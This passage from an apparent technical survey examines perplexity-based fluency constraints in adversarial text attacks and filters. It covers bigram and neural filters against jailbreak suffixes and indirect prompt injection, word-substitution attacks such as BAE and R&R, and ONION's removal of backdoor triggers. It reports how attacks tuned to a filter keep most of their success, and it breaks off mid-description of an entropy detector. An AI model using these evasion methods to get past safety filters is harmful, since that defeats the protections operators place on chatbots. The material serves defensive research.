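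Boreiko and colleagues tried sequences of up to six tokens and found that pairs separated natural text from attack strings better than longer sequences did, even though longer sequences predict text better. In Jurafsky and Martin's newspaper example, perplexity falls from 962 for single words to 170 for bigrams and 109 for trigrams. Pairs work better for filtering because the training text covers them more fully. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible pairs, so a trillion tokens of training text provide roughly a thousand observations per possible pair. It has 33 trillion possible triples, far more than the training text could contain. Ordinary writing therefore includes many triples that never appeared in training, and the threshold has to rise to let it through.

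### Effect on attacks

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attack methods on ten chatbots. Two of the methods optimise strings of tokens without regard for fluency. The filter cut the average success rate of one from 89% to zero and of the other from 28% to about 1%. (The paper reports 9% for the second, but its own figures for the ten chatbots average 0.9%.) Success rates for the three methods that produce fairly fluent text fell much less, from 22% to 16%, from 14% to 13% and from 10% to 9%.

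Attacks tuned to the filter lose only part of their success. The strongest attack's average success rate fell from 89% to 82%, and the other four, which started between 10% and 28%, lost at most four percentage points.

The tuned text is still not readable. For the strongest attack on Llama2-7b, an open chatbot from Meta, the median bigram perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the bigram filter's threshold. When Boreiko and colleagues scored the same text with Llama2-7b itself, the median was 56,338, far above the threshold of 5,000 for their neural filter for that model, which also passes 99.9% of natural text. Passing the bigram filter is weak evidence that a person could read the text, especially when the writer has optimised against the filter.

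When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the filter's threshold so that 95% of natural text passed instead of 99.9%, the strongest attack's success rate on Llama2-7b fell from 63% to roughly 25% or less. However, the stricter filter wrongly blocks fifty times as much natural text, which they concede may be unacceptable in practice.

### False rejections

The 0.1% failure rate applies to each window, and a single failing window blocks the whole input, so the filter can block a much larger share of long inputs. A message of 1,000 tokens contains 125 non-overlapping windows. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the filter would block about 12% of such messages. Failures probably cluster in a few strange texts, which would lower this figure, while the overlapping windows would raise it. Boreiko and colleagues also checked complete prompts from a public set of chatbot instructions,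 and 99.9% passed, but those prompts average only 30 tokens, so the result may not hold for long emails or documents.

The filter does much worse in some languages other than English. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful English requests from a benchmark into twelve languages and counted how many the filter blocked. The requests are written in normal sentences, so a readability check should pass them even though they are harmful. The filter blocked one of the 300 (0.3%) in English.

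| Language | Blocked | Language | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Korean | 0.0% |
| German | 29.0% | Chinese | 0.0% |

Boreiko and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to morphology, how a language builds words from parts. They class Finnish, Hungarian, Czech, Polish, Turkish and Russian as complex and find an average rejection rate of 41.8% for these, compared with 15.5% for the other six. They conclude that the filter generalises well on average, even though Dolma is officially an English collection.

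The rates match differences in script better than differences in morphology. The eight languages written in the Latin alphabet have rates between 17.3% and 68.7%, averaging 43%. The four written in other scripts, including Russian with its complex morphology, all have rates of 1% or less. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is a likely cause. It was designed mainly for English, so it probably cuts a Finnish word into fragments of English words, in an order that is rare in English. Characters in other scripts have their own tokens or are split into very small units, and these mostly occur next to each other.

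The filter blocked 0% of readable Chinese text, but this does not prove that it works in Chinese, because Boreiko and colleagues did not measure how much scrambled Chinese text it lets through. It also blocks more than half of all Polish requests, so whatever the cause, no operator could use it for a chatbot with Polish users. An operator would need n-gram counts from Polish text and a tokenizer that suits Polish.

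Dialects of English raise a similar difficulty. Jurafsky and Martin cite tweets in African American English that use "finna", which marks the immediate future, and "den" for "then". Word pairs containing these terms are rare or missing in edited prose. Boreiko and colleagues include Reddit posts in their data, which should help, but they report no test on dialects.

### Comparison with a neural filter

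The main alternative is to compute perplexity with a neural language model, as *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) does for whole prompts and for windows of text. Boreiko and colleagues tuned their strongest attack to each filter and ran it against Llama2-7b on 50 requests. It succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% with either the bigram filter or the neural one. With only 50 requests, the exact tie is partly luck, but there is no sign that the neural filter protects better against a tuned attack.

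The bigram filter needs only a large table of counts and no graphics processor. This advantage matters less to a chatbot operator, because the chatbot already computes the probability of each token as it runs. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that a well-built neural filter may therefore require no extra computation.

The bigram filter saves computing for researchers who test attacks, because a generator has to score many candidates. The tuned attack needed about 4.5 times as much computing against the neural filter as against the bigram filter. Boreiko and colleagues regard the extra computing as a drawback, because it makes a system look robust when the tester has merely run out of computing time. That is a good reason to use the bigram model as a standard for comparing attacks. An operator might reasonably see the extra computing as an advantage,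 since attackers would need it too.

The bigram model has a clearer advantage in interpretability. Its score is a product of pair probabilities, so anyone can list the pairs that caused a rejection and look up how often each occurs in the training text. Boreiko and colleagues also traced pairs to their sources and found that one tuned attack on Llama2-7b drew unusually many of its pairs from Reddit. A neural model's probabilities don't break down into counts. The bigram score also stays the same whichever chatbot the filter protects, whereas perplexity computed with the chatbot itself changes from model to model.

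### What short contexts miss

A bigram model scores each word using only the word before it, so it can't catch errors that depend on words further apart. In "The sisters who met Cheryl bakes", the verb should be "bake", to agree with "sisters", but a bigram model will normally give "Cheryl bakes" a higher probability than "Cheryl bake".

Longer n-grams help less than one might expect. *BLiMP* (2019) presents a test of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one acceptable and one not, that usually differ in a single word. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The test included a 5-gram model with counts from 3.1 billion tokens:

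| | All pairs | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-2 | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| People | 88.6% | 90.9% |

A filter has a harder task, because it sees only one sentence of each pair.

Some of the 5-gram model's errors come from missing data rather than a short window. The model was fairly good at choosing between "Ron saw that man" and "Ron saw that men". When an adjective came in between, as in "that nice man" and "that nice men", its accuracy dropped by 35 percentage points on average, while the neural models lost only 3 to 5. Five words are enough to include both "that" and "men", but each particular combination of "that", an adjective and a noun is rare, and the counts for one adjective don't carry over to another. Jurafsky and Martin say a basic weakness of n-gram models is that they can't generalise from one text to another unless the words are identical.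 Neural models can, because they give similar representations to words that occur in similar contexts.

The same weakness makes an n-gram model give poor scores to rare but sound text. If the small training text from the first example contains "soporific" 10 times but never "a soporific" or "soporific flick", then "a soporific flick" has a perplexity of about 10,500, the same as "a grates flick". No threshold can separate the good English phrase from the bad one, because their counts are identical. More training text helps with "soporific", but there will always be rarer words and newer combinations.

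### The six test sentences

The verdicts below follow from the formulas and were not measured. The first column assumes a generator that can compare the altered text with its original. The second assumes that Boreiko and colleagues' filter receives each text inside a longer, ordinary message, because most of the six texts are shorter than a full window.

| Text | Comparison with the original | Eight-token filter |
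|---|---|---|
| "A grates, lanky flick" | Penalty for "a grates" | Passes |
| "among those peopleg" | Penalty for the stray letter | Passes |
| "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz bro anderson anderson" | Penalty for most pairs | Uncertain |
| "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | Penalty for "sappy motorbike" | Passes |
| "Gargantuan character interaction" | Penalty for "gargantuan character" | Passes |
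| "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" | No original | Passes |

The comparison works well here because each bad substitution creates at least one pair that is much rarer than the one it replaced. However, it doesn't rank the faults by how much they matter to a reader, and even neural perplexity fails to do this. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045, so the typo scores far worse than the reversed meaning. A generator that picks the most probable candidate might likewise avoid "peopleg", which readers can easily understand, and accept a common noun that changes what the review is about.

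The filter is too lenient on faults confined to one or two words, and splitting words into tokens makes it weaker still. If the tokenizer cuts "grates" into "gr" and "ates", the filter first looks up "a" followed by "gr", which is common because of phrases like "a great" and "a group". It then looks up "gr" followed by "ates", which is just the spelling of the word, so neither pair shows that a noun is missing. The string of office words is the only one of the six with a fault in nearly every position, but even there the pairs inside words such as "hourahead" and "anderson" may pull the average below the threshold.

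Chomsky's sentence gets through a filter built from a trillion tokens partly because its word pairs are probably in the counts. If none of those pairs occurred in the small training text of the first example, add-one smoothing would give every prediction a probability of 1 in 10,000 or slightly less, and the sentence would score about as badly as "a grates flick". Its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", would get almost the same score, so Chomsky's claim that a statistical model can't distinguish the two is very nearly true of this small model.

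## Neural language models as a constraint on the text generator

A neural language model replaces the table of counts with a function learned from text. It converts the context tokens into embeddings, combines them and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The context can run to thousands of tokens, so the model can give "motorbike" a low probability in a film review even if it suits the word before it. Because the model generalises between similar words, it can also give "a soporific flick" a reasonable probability even if the phrase never appeared in its training text.

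A causal model, such as GPT-2, predicts each token from the tokens before it, while a masked model, such as BERT, also uses the tokens after it. A generator can use these models to discard bad candidates, propose new ones, penalize improbable text or write the whole text.

### Filtering words after the generator proposes them

GeneticAttack, which made about as many grammar errors as people who altered reviews by hand, contains a language-model filter. It comes from Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, and it replaces a word in three steps:

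1. Collect the word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted for synonyms, and drop any that lie further away than 0.5.
2. Put each neighbour into the sentence, score the result with a language model from Google, and keep the best four.
3. Of those four, choose the one that most raises the victim's probability for the wrong label.

The filter ranks candidates but sets no minimum score. It keeps four words even if all eight candidates are bad, and it removes none if only four neighbours lie within the distance limit. In one published example, "considered" became "regarded", which produced the ungrammatical "the one part I regarded slightly funny". The filter also ranks candidates using the partly altered text, so an odd word from an earlier edit becomes part of the context for the next one.

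The generator fooled a classifier of IMDb film reviews in 97% of attempts and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Twenty volunteers labelled the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their labels matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated each altered review against its original from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues call a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale.

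Genetic word substitution is still in use. In the best case, the attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, 2026) cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%.

### Letting a masked model propose the words

A filter can only select from the words it is given, and a word's neighbours in an embedding space are the same whatever sentence it appears in. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where a context-free synonym list might suggest "broke" for "poor". BAE instead blanks out the word and takes BERT's 50 most probable fillers. It drops those that are a different part of speech or that lower the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8, then picks the one that works best against the victim model.

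BAE's output looks much better than TextFooler's. For "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". On one set of reviews, judges rated the naturalness of the originals 4.26 on a scale of 1 to 5, BAE's versions 3.91 and TextFooler's 3.17. But BAE's attacks succeeded less often, leaving a BERT classifier with 46% accuracy on IMDb reviews, compared with 32% for TextFooler's.

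These ratings conflict with the grammar-checker counts from Mozes and colleagues, in which BAE made by far the most errors. One likely cause of the errors is that BERT's vocabulary contains word fragments as well as whole words. A fragment can be a probable filler, and neither of BAE's filters is designed to remove it, which would explain "one of the liest movies".

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) treats words that BERT splits into pieces separately, listing combinations of replacement pieces and ranking them by perplexity. It also leaves the original word visible instead of masking it, which keeps BERT's predictions closer to the original meaning. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", the model has no basis for ranking "cat" above "dog". Leaving the words in place also saves computing, because one pass through BERT yields candidates for every position. An attack on an IMDb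 review took 16 seconds on average, compared with 42 for TextFooler and 2,582 for GeneticAttack.

Human judges scored the grammar of BERT-Attack's altered film reviews at 3.7 out of 5, against 3.9 for the originals.

### Why a probable word can still be wrong

Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". The new sentence is fluent but means the opposite. A masked language model estimates P(word | surrounding words), and the two sentences are identical once that word is masked. Opposites occur in the same contexts, so the model gives them similar probabilities.

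The search makes this worse because a generator attacking a sentiment classifier picks the candidate that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the original label, and an antonym should do that. If the classifier then changes its label, it is correct, but the generator still records a success. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, show BAE replacing "silly" with "wonderful" in "the only reason to watch this silly film".

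BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, but only in sentiment tasks, and Li and colleagues concede that some antonyms and irrelevant words remain. They also tested it on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. People's accuracy on that task fell from 90% on the original texts to 70% on the altered ones, while on film reviews it fell from 91% to 85%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in inference accuracy to the many words that the paired sentences share, because changing one makes the relation harder to judge. The lack of an antonym filter for this task may also have contributed.

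### Adding log-probability to the objective

A generator can also use log-probability as a soft penalty. For a text of n tokens it minimises

attack loss(x′) + λ · [−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)],

where the attack loss is low when the victim errs. The part in brackets is the average negative log-probability per token, also called cross-entropy, and it equals the logarithm of the perplexity.

The weight λ determines how much fluency affects the generator's choice of text. Suppose candidate A has an attack loss of 0.5 and a cross-entropy of 6 (a perplexity of about 400), and candidate B has an attack loss of 2 and a cross-entropy of 4 (a perplexity of about 55). Their total losses are 0.5 + 6λ and 2 + 4λ, so the generator chooses A when λ is below 0.75 and B when it is above. At λ = 0 fluency has no effect, while a very large λ yields whatever text the language model finds most probable,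 regardless of its effect on the victim.

The most probable text is often not good prose, because text with a very low cross-entropy often repeats the same word. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for programs that rewrite text to change a language model's behaviour, therefore counts only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, or a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100. In a sample of outputs, people tended to rate texts with lower cross-entropy as more fluent, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation is probably this high partly because the sample covered a wide range of quality, and it is easier to rank gibberish below ordinary prose than to rank two decent sentences.

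Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, add a third term to this objective for similarity to the original text. Gradient methods need quantities that can change smoothly, so the attack gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The victim and the language model receive an average of token embeddings weighted by these probabilities, and the attack adjusts the probabilities to reduce the total loss. It then draws tokens from them until the victim makes a mistake. The method reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%.

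To isolate the effect of the fluency term, Guo and colleagues generated the same news items with and without it and kept all other settings fixed. The comparison consists of example texts, not measurements, but the difference is obvious:

| Original | Without the fluency term | With the fluency term |
|---|---|---|
| "The European Commission" | "Thecom Commission" | "The eurozone Union" |
| "accession talks with Turkey" | "accessrage negotiations with Turkey" | "accession talks with Barcelona" |
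| "The number of personal computers worldwide is expected to double" | "The number of personal computers worldwide pensions expected to doublearound" | "The number of personal consumers worldwide is expected to double" |

The term removed the invented words but did not improve accuracy. In the last two rows, the garbled version keeps the story's subject, while the fluent version changes it. The classifier labelled the story about "personal consumers" as business news instead of science, and a reader might well agree with that label.

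Newer work takes the same approach. *ContextBench* and *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) both balance an attack or steering goal against the naturalness of the text.

### A combined score that can undo edits

Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, argue that a generator should not simply choose the edit that hurts the victim most, because such edits tend to change words that are critical to the meaning or to bring in rare ones. Their generator, whose name stands for "rewrite and rollback", judges every edit by a single critique score, the sum of three penalties:

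- 5 · min(1 − perplexity(x′)/perplexity(x), 0)
- 20 · min(similarity(x, x′) − 0.95, 0)
- 2 · min(log-probability of the best wrong label − log-probability of the correct label, 0)

Each penalty is zero once the text meets the corresponding requirement, so the best possible score is zero. Doubling the original's perplexity subtracts 5 points, and a fall in similarity to 0.90 subtracts 1. If there are two labels and the victim model still assigns 90% probability to the correct one, the score drops by about 4.4. Unlike the bound that Kuleshov and colleagues used, the fluency penalty never lowers a text's score for being more probable than the original.

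At each step, the program masks three consecutive words and fills the gap with words drawn at random, favouring those that suit both the context and the original meaning. It accepts any rewrite that raises the score. If the score falls by d, it accepts the rewrite with probability e^(−d), which is 37% for a loss of 1 point and less than 1% for a loss of 5. Accepting some lower-scoring rewrites helps the search get past points where no single rewrite would raise the score. A version that accepted only improvements did worse.

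Rewriting also leaves behind changes that aren't needed to fool the victim. After every ten rewrites, the rollback step checks the differences from the original one at a time and reverses each one if the victim still makes the error without it. A reversal can break the grammar, but later rewrites can repair it. Xu and colleagues found that this schedule worked better than a single rollback at the end, which in turn worked better than no rollback.

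At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, R&R fooled a BERT classifier of news topics in 54.1% of attempts, compared with 28.8% for CLARE, another masked-model generator, and 16.8% for TextFooler. Human judges rated R&R's text the most fluent on four of five datasets. CLARE did better on the fifth, hate speech from Twitter, where Xu and colleagues suspect that noisy writing made the automatic measures less reliable. R&R's average fluency scores were still only 3.14 to 3.94, on a scale where 3 means a meaningful sentence with a few grammar errors and 5 means a perfect one.

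### Trading fluency against strength in interpretability research

Some researchers optimise text to find out what a part of a language model responds to, rather than to cause an error. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) introduced evolutionary prompt optimisation for this purpose. Its objective has the same form as the one above, but replaces the attack loss with the activation of a chosen neuron or the score of a chosen output token.

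They found no reliable way to choose λ in advance, because the best value varies from one target to the next. The program therefore keeps eight texts at once, each the best found so far for its own λ, with weights from 0.1 to 10. The user gets the whole range and picks a compromise afterwards. In one run the goal was a twelve-token text after which the model would predict "dog", without the word itself appearing in the text:

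| Perplexity | Probability of "dog" relative to its strongest rival | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.2 | "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" |
| 94 | 3 | "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your" |
| 208 | 26 | "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" |
| 6,718 | 97 | "canine not running", then code symbols and scattered words |
| 18,840 | 101 | "canine reading Bh triv", then stray punctuation |

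The first steps away from fluency gain a lot while raising perplexity only a little, but the last step nearly triples the perplexity for almost no gain. For comparison, twelve-token extracts from the model's training data typically have a perplexity of about 40, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below about 400 as within the normal range. They also report that using a larger language model in the fluency term makes the results easier for people to understand.

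The less fluent texts can also be useful for interpretation. One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example", and the search revealed that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple". A strict fluency requirement might have hidden this.

Changing one token at a time limits how far the trade-off between fluency and effectiveness can improve, because a text may need several simultaneous changes, each of which may make it worse on its own. Graham and colleagues got better results by periodically having another language model rewrite the text. *ADAPT* (2026) describes one of their variants as keeping the tokens that activate the target most and regenerating the words around them.

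### When a fluency penalty does not help

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) collected 100 of a chatbot's responses to an ordinary prompt, then searched for another prompt that would make those responses as probable as possible. The task therefore had a known, readable answer, the original prompt. They measured how closely the two prompts matched by the KL divergence between their response distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

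The search produced garbled strings that matched better than sensible paraphrases did. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. An optimised string of word fragments, ending in "of stars efect", had a divergence of 4.4.

Melamed and colleagues then tried two repairs on 100 prompts. Adding a fluency penalty produced prompts with fewer strange tokens but a worse match, and the version without the penalty won 70% of the comparisons. (The printed formula gives the penalty the wrong sign, which would reward improbable prompts, but the text and results are consistent with a normal penalty.) The other repair removed the roughly 15,000 of 32,000 tokens that did not appear in an English corpus. It made no statistically significant difference to the match.

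Neither repair made the prompts readable. For "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", the penalised search returned "WHERE6 cantre cityzystitz divent more eco GreeZcaptx". The restricted vocabulary gave a string that began "conserplaninger eco'(friendly jak porei cities". Restricting the search to tokens found in English text does not rule out invented words, because many of those tokens are word fragments. Users also cannot simply delete the odd tokens, because replacing one token in an optimised prompt generally changed the responses more than replacing one in the original.

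A fluency penalty normally makes the match worse, since the generator has to meet two goals. But in this experiment the original prompt was both fluent and a perfect match, so fluency and accuracy did not have to conflict. The penalty could have guided the search towards that prompt but did not. This points to a weakness in the search more than to a real trade-off, which fits the finding that a search changing one token at a time gets stuck.

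### Adversarial examples written by large language models

Large language models first entered this work as a source of synonyms. In 2023 Wang and colleagues gave a chatbot model the whole sentence and requested 15 synonyms that would preserve its meaning and grammar. Their generator, LLM-Attack, then tested the words against the victim as TextFooler does. It also left names and pronouns alone, since changes to these are easy to notice. They ran all three generators below under the same constraints, and two evaluators judged the successful examples:

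| Generator | Success rate on IMDb | Judged computer-altered | Evaluators' label matched the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 76.0% | 56.5% | 78.3% |
| BAE | 36.4% | 39.1% | 77.2% |
| LLM-Attack | 53.7% | 13.0% | 89.1% |

Evaluators chose the correct label for 90.2% of unaltered texts, so LLM-Attack's examples were almost as clear as the originals. With only two evaluators, the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap in suspicion is large.

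In newer work, the language model writes the variant itself. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses several models together to write text that misleads another language model used as a classifier, and counts a sentence as adversarial only if it keeps the original meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews similar research, including a 2025 study in which language models wrote examples that challenged misinformation detectors. It also describes SECA, a 2025 method that changes a model's behaviour by rewording a request without changing its meaning. Defences that look for obfuscated text or unnatural suffixes are not enough to stop such rewording.

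A language model that rewrites the whole sentence avoids the most common faults of word substitution because it can adjust articles and verb endings to suit the new word. It also conditions on the original sentence, sampling from P(x′ | x, instructions), whereas a masked model predicts a replacement without using the word it replaces. The rewrite can still change the meaning, and a fluency score will seldom detect this because faithful and unfaithful rewrites are both well written.

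### The six test sentences

These verdicts again come from reasoning, not measurement. Those in the middle column apply to a neural model that compares the altered text with its original, as in R&R. Those in the last column are about whether a masked model would have suggested the faulty wording at all.

| Text | Comparison with the original | Masked model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| "A grates, lanky flick" | Heavy penalty | Very unlikely |
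| "among those peopleg" | Heavy penalty | Only by joining fragments |
| "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz bro anderson anderson" | Heavy penalty, less for the repeated name | Very unlikely |
| "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | Penalty, mostly for "motorbike" | "Motorbike" unlikely, the adjectives plausible |
| "Gargantuan character interaction" | Penalty | Unlikely |
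| "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" | No original | Not applicable |

Making an adversarial sentence fluent can hide a change in its meaning. The motorbike sentence was praise before the attack. A masked model would probably suggest "film" instead of "motorbike", and "a baffling and surprisingly sappy film" would pass any reasonable fluency check. But the sentence is no longer praise, so a classifier that labels it negative is correct.

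## Detecting unreadable input by its perplexity

A system that receives text from users has no original version to compare it with, so its filter has to compare the text's perplexity with a fixed threshold. Much recent work on such filters concerns chatbots, where the unreadable text is often a passage that a program has optimised and attached to an otherwise normal request. A filter can score the whole input, short stretches of it or individual words.

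### Whole inputs, windows and single words

A whole-input filter blocks any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, so a short strange passage can go undetected in a long text. Suppose a prompt contains 190 tokens of normal prose with a perplexity of 30 and 10 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000. The natural logarithms are 3.40 and 9.21, so the average over all tokens is (190 × 3.40 + 10 × 9.21) / 200 = 3.69. This corresponds to a perplexity of 40, which is lower than that of many ordinary prompts.

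A ten-token window that covers exactly the gibberish has a perplexity of 10,000. If the filter cuts the text into separate chunks, the gibberish may be split evenly between two of them, and each then scores only about 550. Sliding the window one token at a time ensures that one window covers all the gibberish.

Window length matters too. A twenty-token window can't have a perplexity above 550 here, because at least half of it is normal prose. In a very short window, a single rare but legitimate word can raise the perplexity sharply. A surname with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a ten-token window of this prose to about 85, and of a two-token window to about 5,500.

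Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, score single words, and they remove the suspicious ones instead of blocking the text. They wanted to protect classifiers against backdoors. In a backdoor attack, somebody tampers with a model's training so that it gives a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears, often a meaningless word such as "cf". ONION deletes each word in turn and gives it a suspicion score

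fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and pᵢ its perplexity without word i. It then removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. With invented figures, if "I really love cf this 3D movie" has a perplexity of 600 and deleting "cf" lowers it to 90, "cf" scores 510. Deleting "movie" might raise the perplexity to 650, for a score of −50.

Across three datasets, ONION cut the success rate of backdoor attacks by 56 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on normal text by about one point. It also removed an average of 0.63 words, mostly rare ones, from each unaltered film review. In one altered review it deleted the trigger "mn" but also "screen", from the phrase "little screen". A sentiment classifier doesn't need that word, but if the filter removes the name of a medicine from a question to a chatbot, the chatbot may answer a different question.

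ONION works less well when the trigger is a whole sentence, because each word fits the words around it. On film reviews, it cut the success rate of such attacks by only 22 to 34 points.

### False rejections at high volume

Even a low false rejection rate (the share of ordinary messages that a filter blocks) matters because ordinary messages usually far outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, one in a thousand messages is an attack, and its filter blocks 70% of attacks and 1% of ordinary messages. The filter would block 700 attacks and 9,990 ordinary messages a day, so 93% of the messages it blocked would be ordinary. Reducing that share to half would require a false rejection rate of about 0.07%.

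For this reason, researchers often fix the false rejection rate first and then report how many attacks the filter catches. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) calibrates a filter on 735 real user prompts, using perplexity per character instead of per token. On one set of fairly natural attack prompts, the filter caught 67.9% at a false rejection rate of 1% and 94.2% at a rate of 5%. The 1% threshold is imprecise because it depends on only the seven or so user prompts with the highest perplexity.

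### The first chatbot filters

Researchers began testing perplexity filters on chatbot prompts in 2023, soon after a method was published for optimising token strings that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts ending in such strings, and nearly 90% scored above 1,000.

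They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases that contained code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages. One fault can be enough to push a short text over a threshold of 1,000, as the typo in "This film is goodd" would. Some one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", had no perplexity score because there was no earlier token to predict them from.

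Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, because the attacks were long, each consisting of a complete request plus an adversarial string, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity were very short. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set. Its overall scores imply no more than two or three false rejections among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. But it missed all 23 human-written attacks, which had perplexities similar to normal text. The ordinary prompts came mostly from English datasets, so the classifier might do worse on long messages in other languages.

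Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested perplexity filters on whole inputs and on ten-token windows in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of harmful requests written in plain English, so that the filter would pass all of them and flag only the optimised strings. Across five chatbots, the filters caught nearly every optimised attack.

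Jain and colleagues then ran the filters on ordinary instructions. On average, the whole-input filter blocked 6.3% of them and the windowed one blocked 8.9%. The rate depended heavily on the chatbot, with the windowed filter blocking 2.5% of prompts for one and 16% for another. They called filtering "heavy-handed" and thought no service could turn away so many users. They suggested that an operator could instead pass suspicious prompts to other defences.

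The way they set the thresholds probably explains part of the problem. The harmful requests are similar in length and style, so their highest perplexity is a poor guide to the perplexity of the varied requests people send a chatbot. Boreiko and colleagues calibrated their bigram filter on ordinary text, which let them choose the false rejection rate in advance.

### Readable attacks

Newer tests confirm that these filters catch gibberish but do little against readable attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google's security researchers tested a filter on instructions that an attacker hides in material the chatbot retrieves, such as an email. They set the filter to block about 1% of harmless emails. On two versions of the Gemini 1.5 model, it caught 75% and 69% of the injections from a method that produces strings of unrelated tokens. It caught none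 from two other methods, which write ordinary sentences.

In their data, the filter worked best with a window of twenty tokens, catching 81% of attacks with no false rejections. Jain and colleagues had found that ten tokens worked best. The right length probably depends on how long the strange passage is, which an operator can't know in advance.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested defences on 100 harmful prompts written in fluent language. The perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials. It failed completely as a defence but was correct as a readability check, because the prompts were readable. They were harmful because of their meaning, which perplexity doesn't measure.

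Some attacks produce text that falls between gibberish and fluent prose. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) examined a method that draws its tokens from a language model's suggestions, which keeps them fairly probable. They attacked classifiers of spam and harmful text, and measured perplexity in a sliding ten-token window on 21 inputs before and after the attack. The attack raised the highest window perplexity in only 2 of the 21 inputs. It raised the average in 9 and lowered it in the other 12.

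The originals also varied too much in perplexity for one threshold to suit them all. Their average window perplexity ranged from 22,000 to 260,000, and their maximum from 300,000 to 2.7 million. Howe and colleagues conclude that any threshold would cause many false rejections or miss many attacks, and that perplexity filtering is useful only alongside other defences.

This test is small, and its 21 cases seem to come from only 13 different texts, because several inputs have identical published scores before the attack. Seven of the 13 have the same highest perplexity, 1.25 million, which suggests that they share a passage, perhaps part of a fixed template. A filter that skipped this passage might have detected more of the attacks.

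An attacker who expects a perplexity filter can also aim for probable text, which weakens every such filter. In 2023 Jain and colleagues found that the optimisation methods of the time struggled to produce strings that were both probable and effective. That protection has since weakened. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted attacks to their bigram filter, the strongest one kept most of its success.

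### A detector that adds up small changes

A fairly fluent attack may still be detectable if it makes the chatbot slightly less certain over many tokens in a row, even when no single token or window looks alarming. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* partly uses this signal by judging each token's probability together with evidence from its neighbours. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, add up the evidence along the whole message. They treat the problem as changepoint detection, which means finding the point where a series of measurements starts to behave differently.

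They measure the entropy of the chatbot's prediction at each position t:

Hₜ = −Σ P(v | earlier tokens) · log P(v | earlier tokens), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, whereas perplexity depends on the probability the model assigned to the token that actually appears. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17.

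The detector works in four steps:

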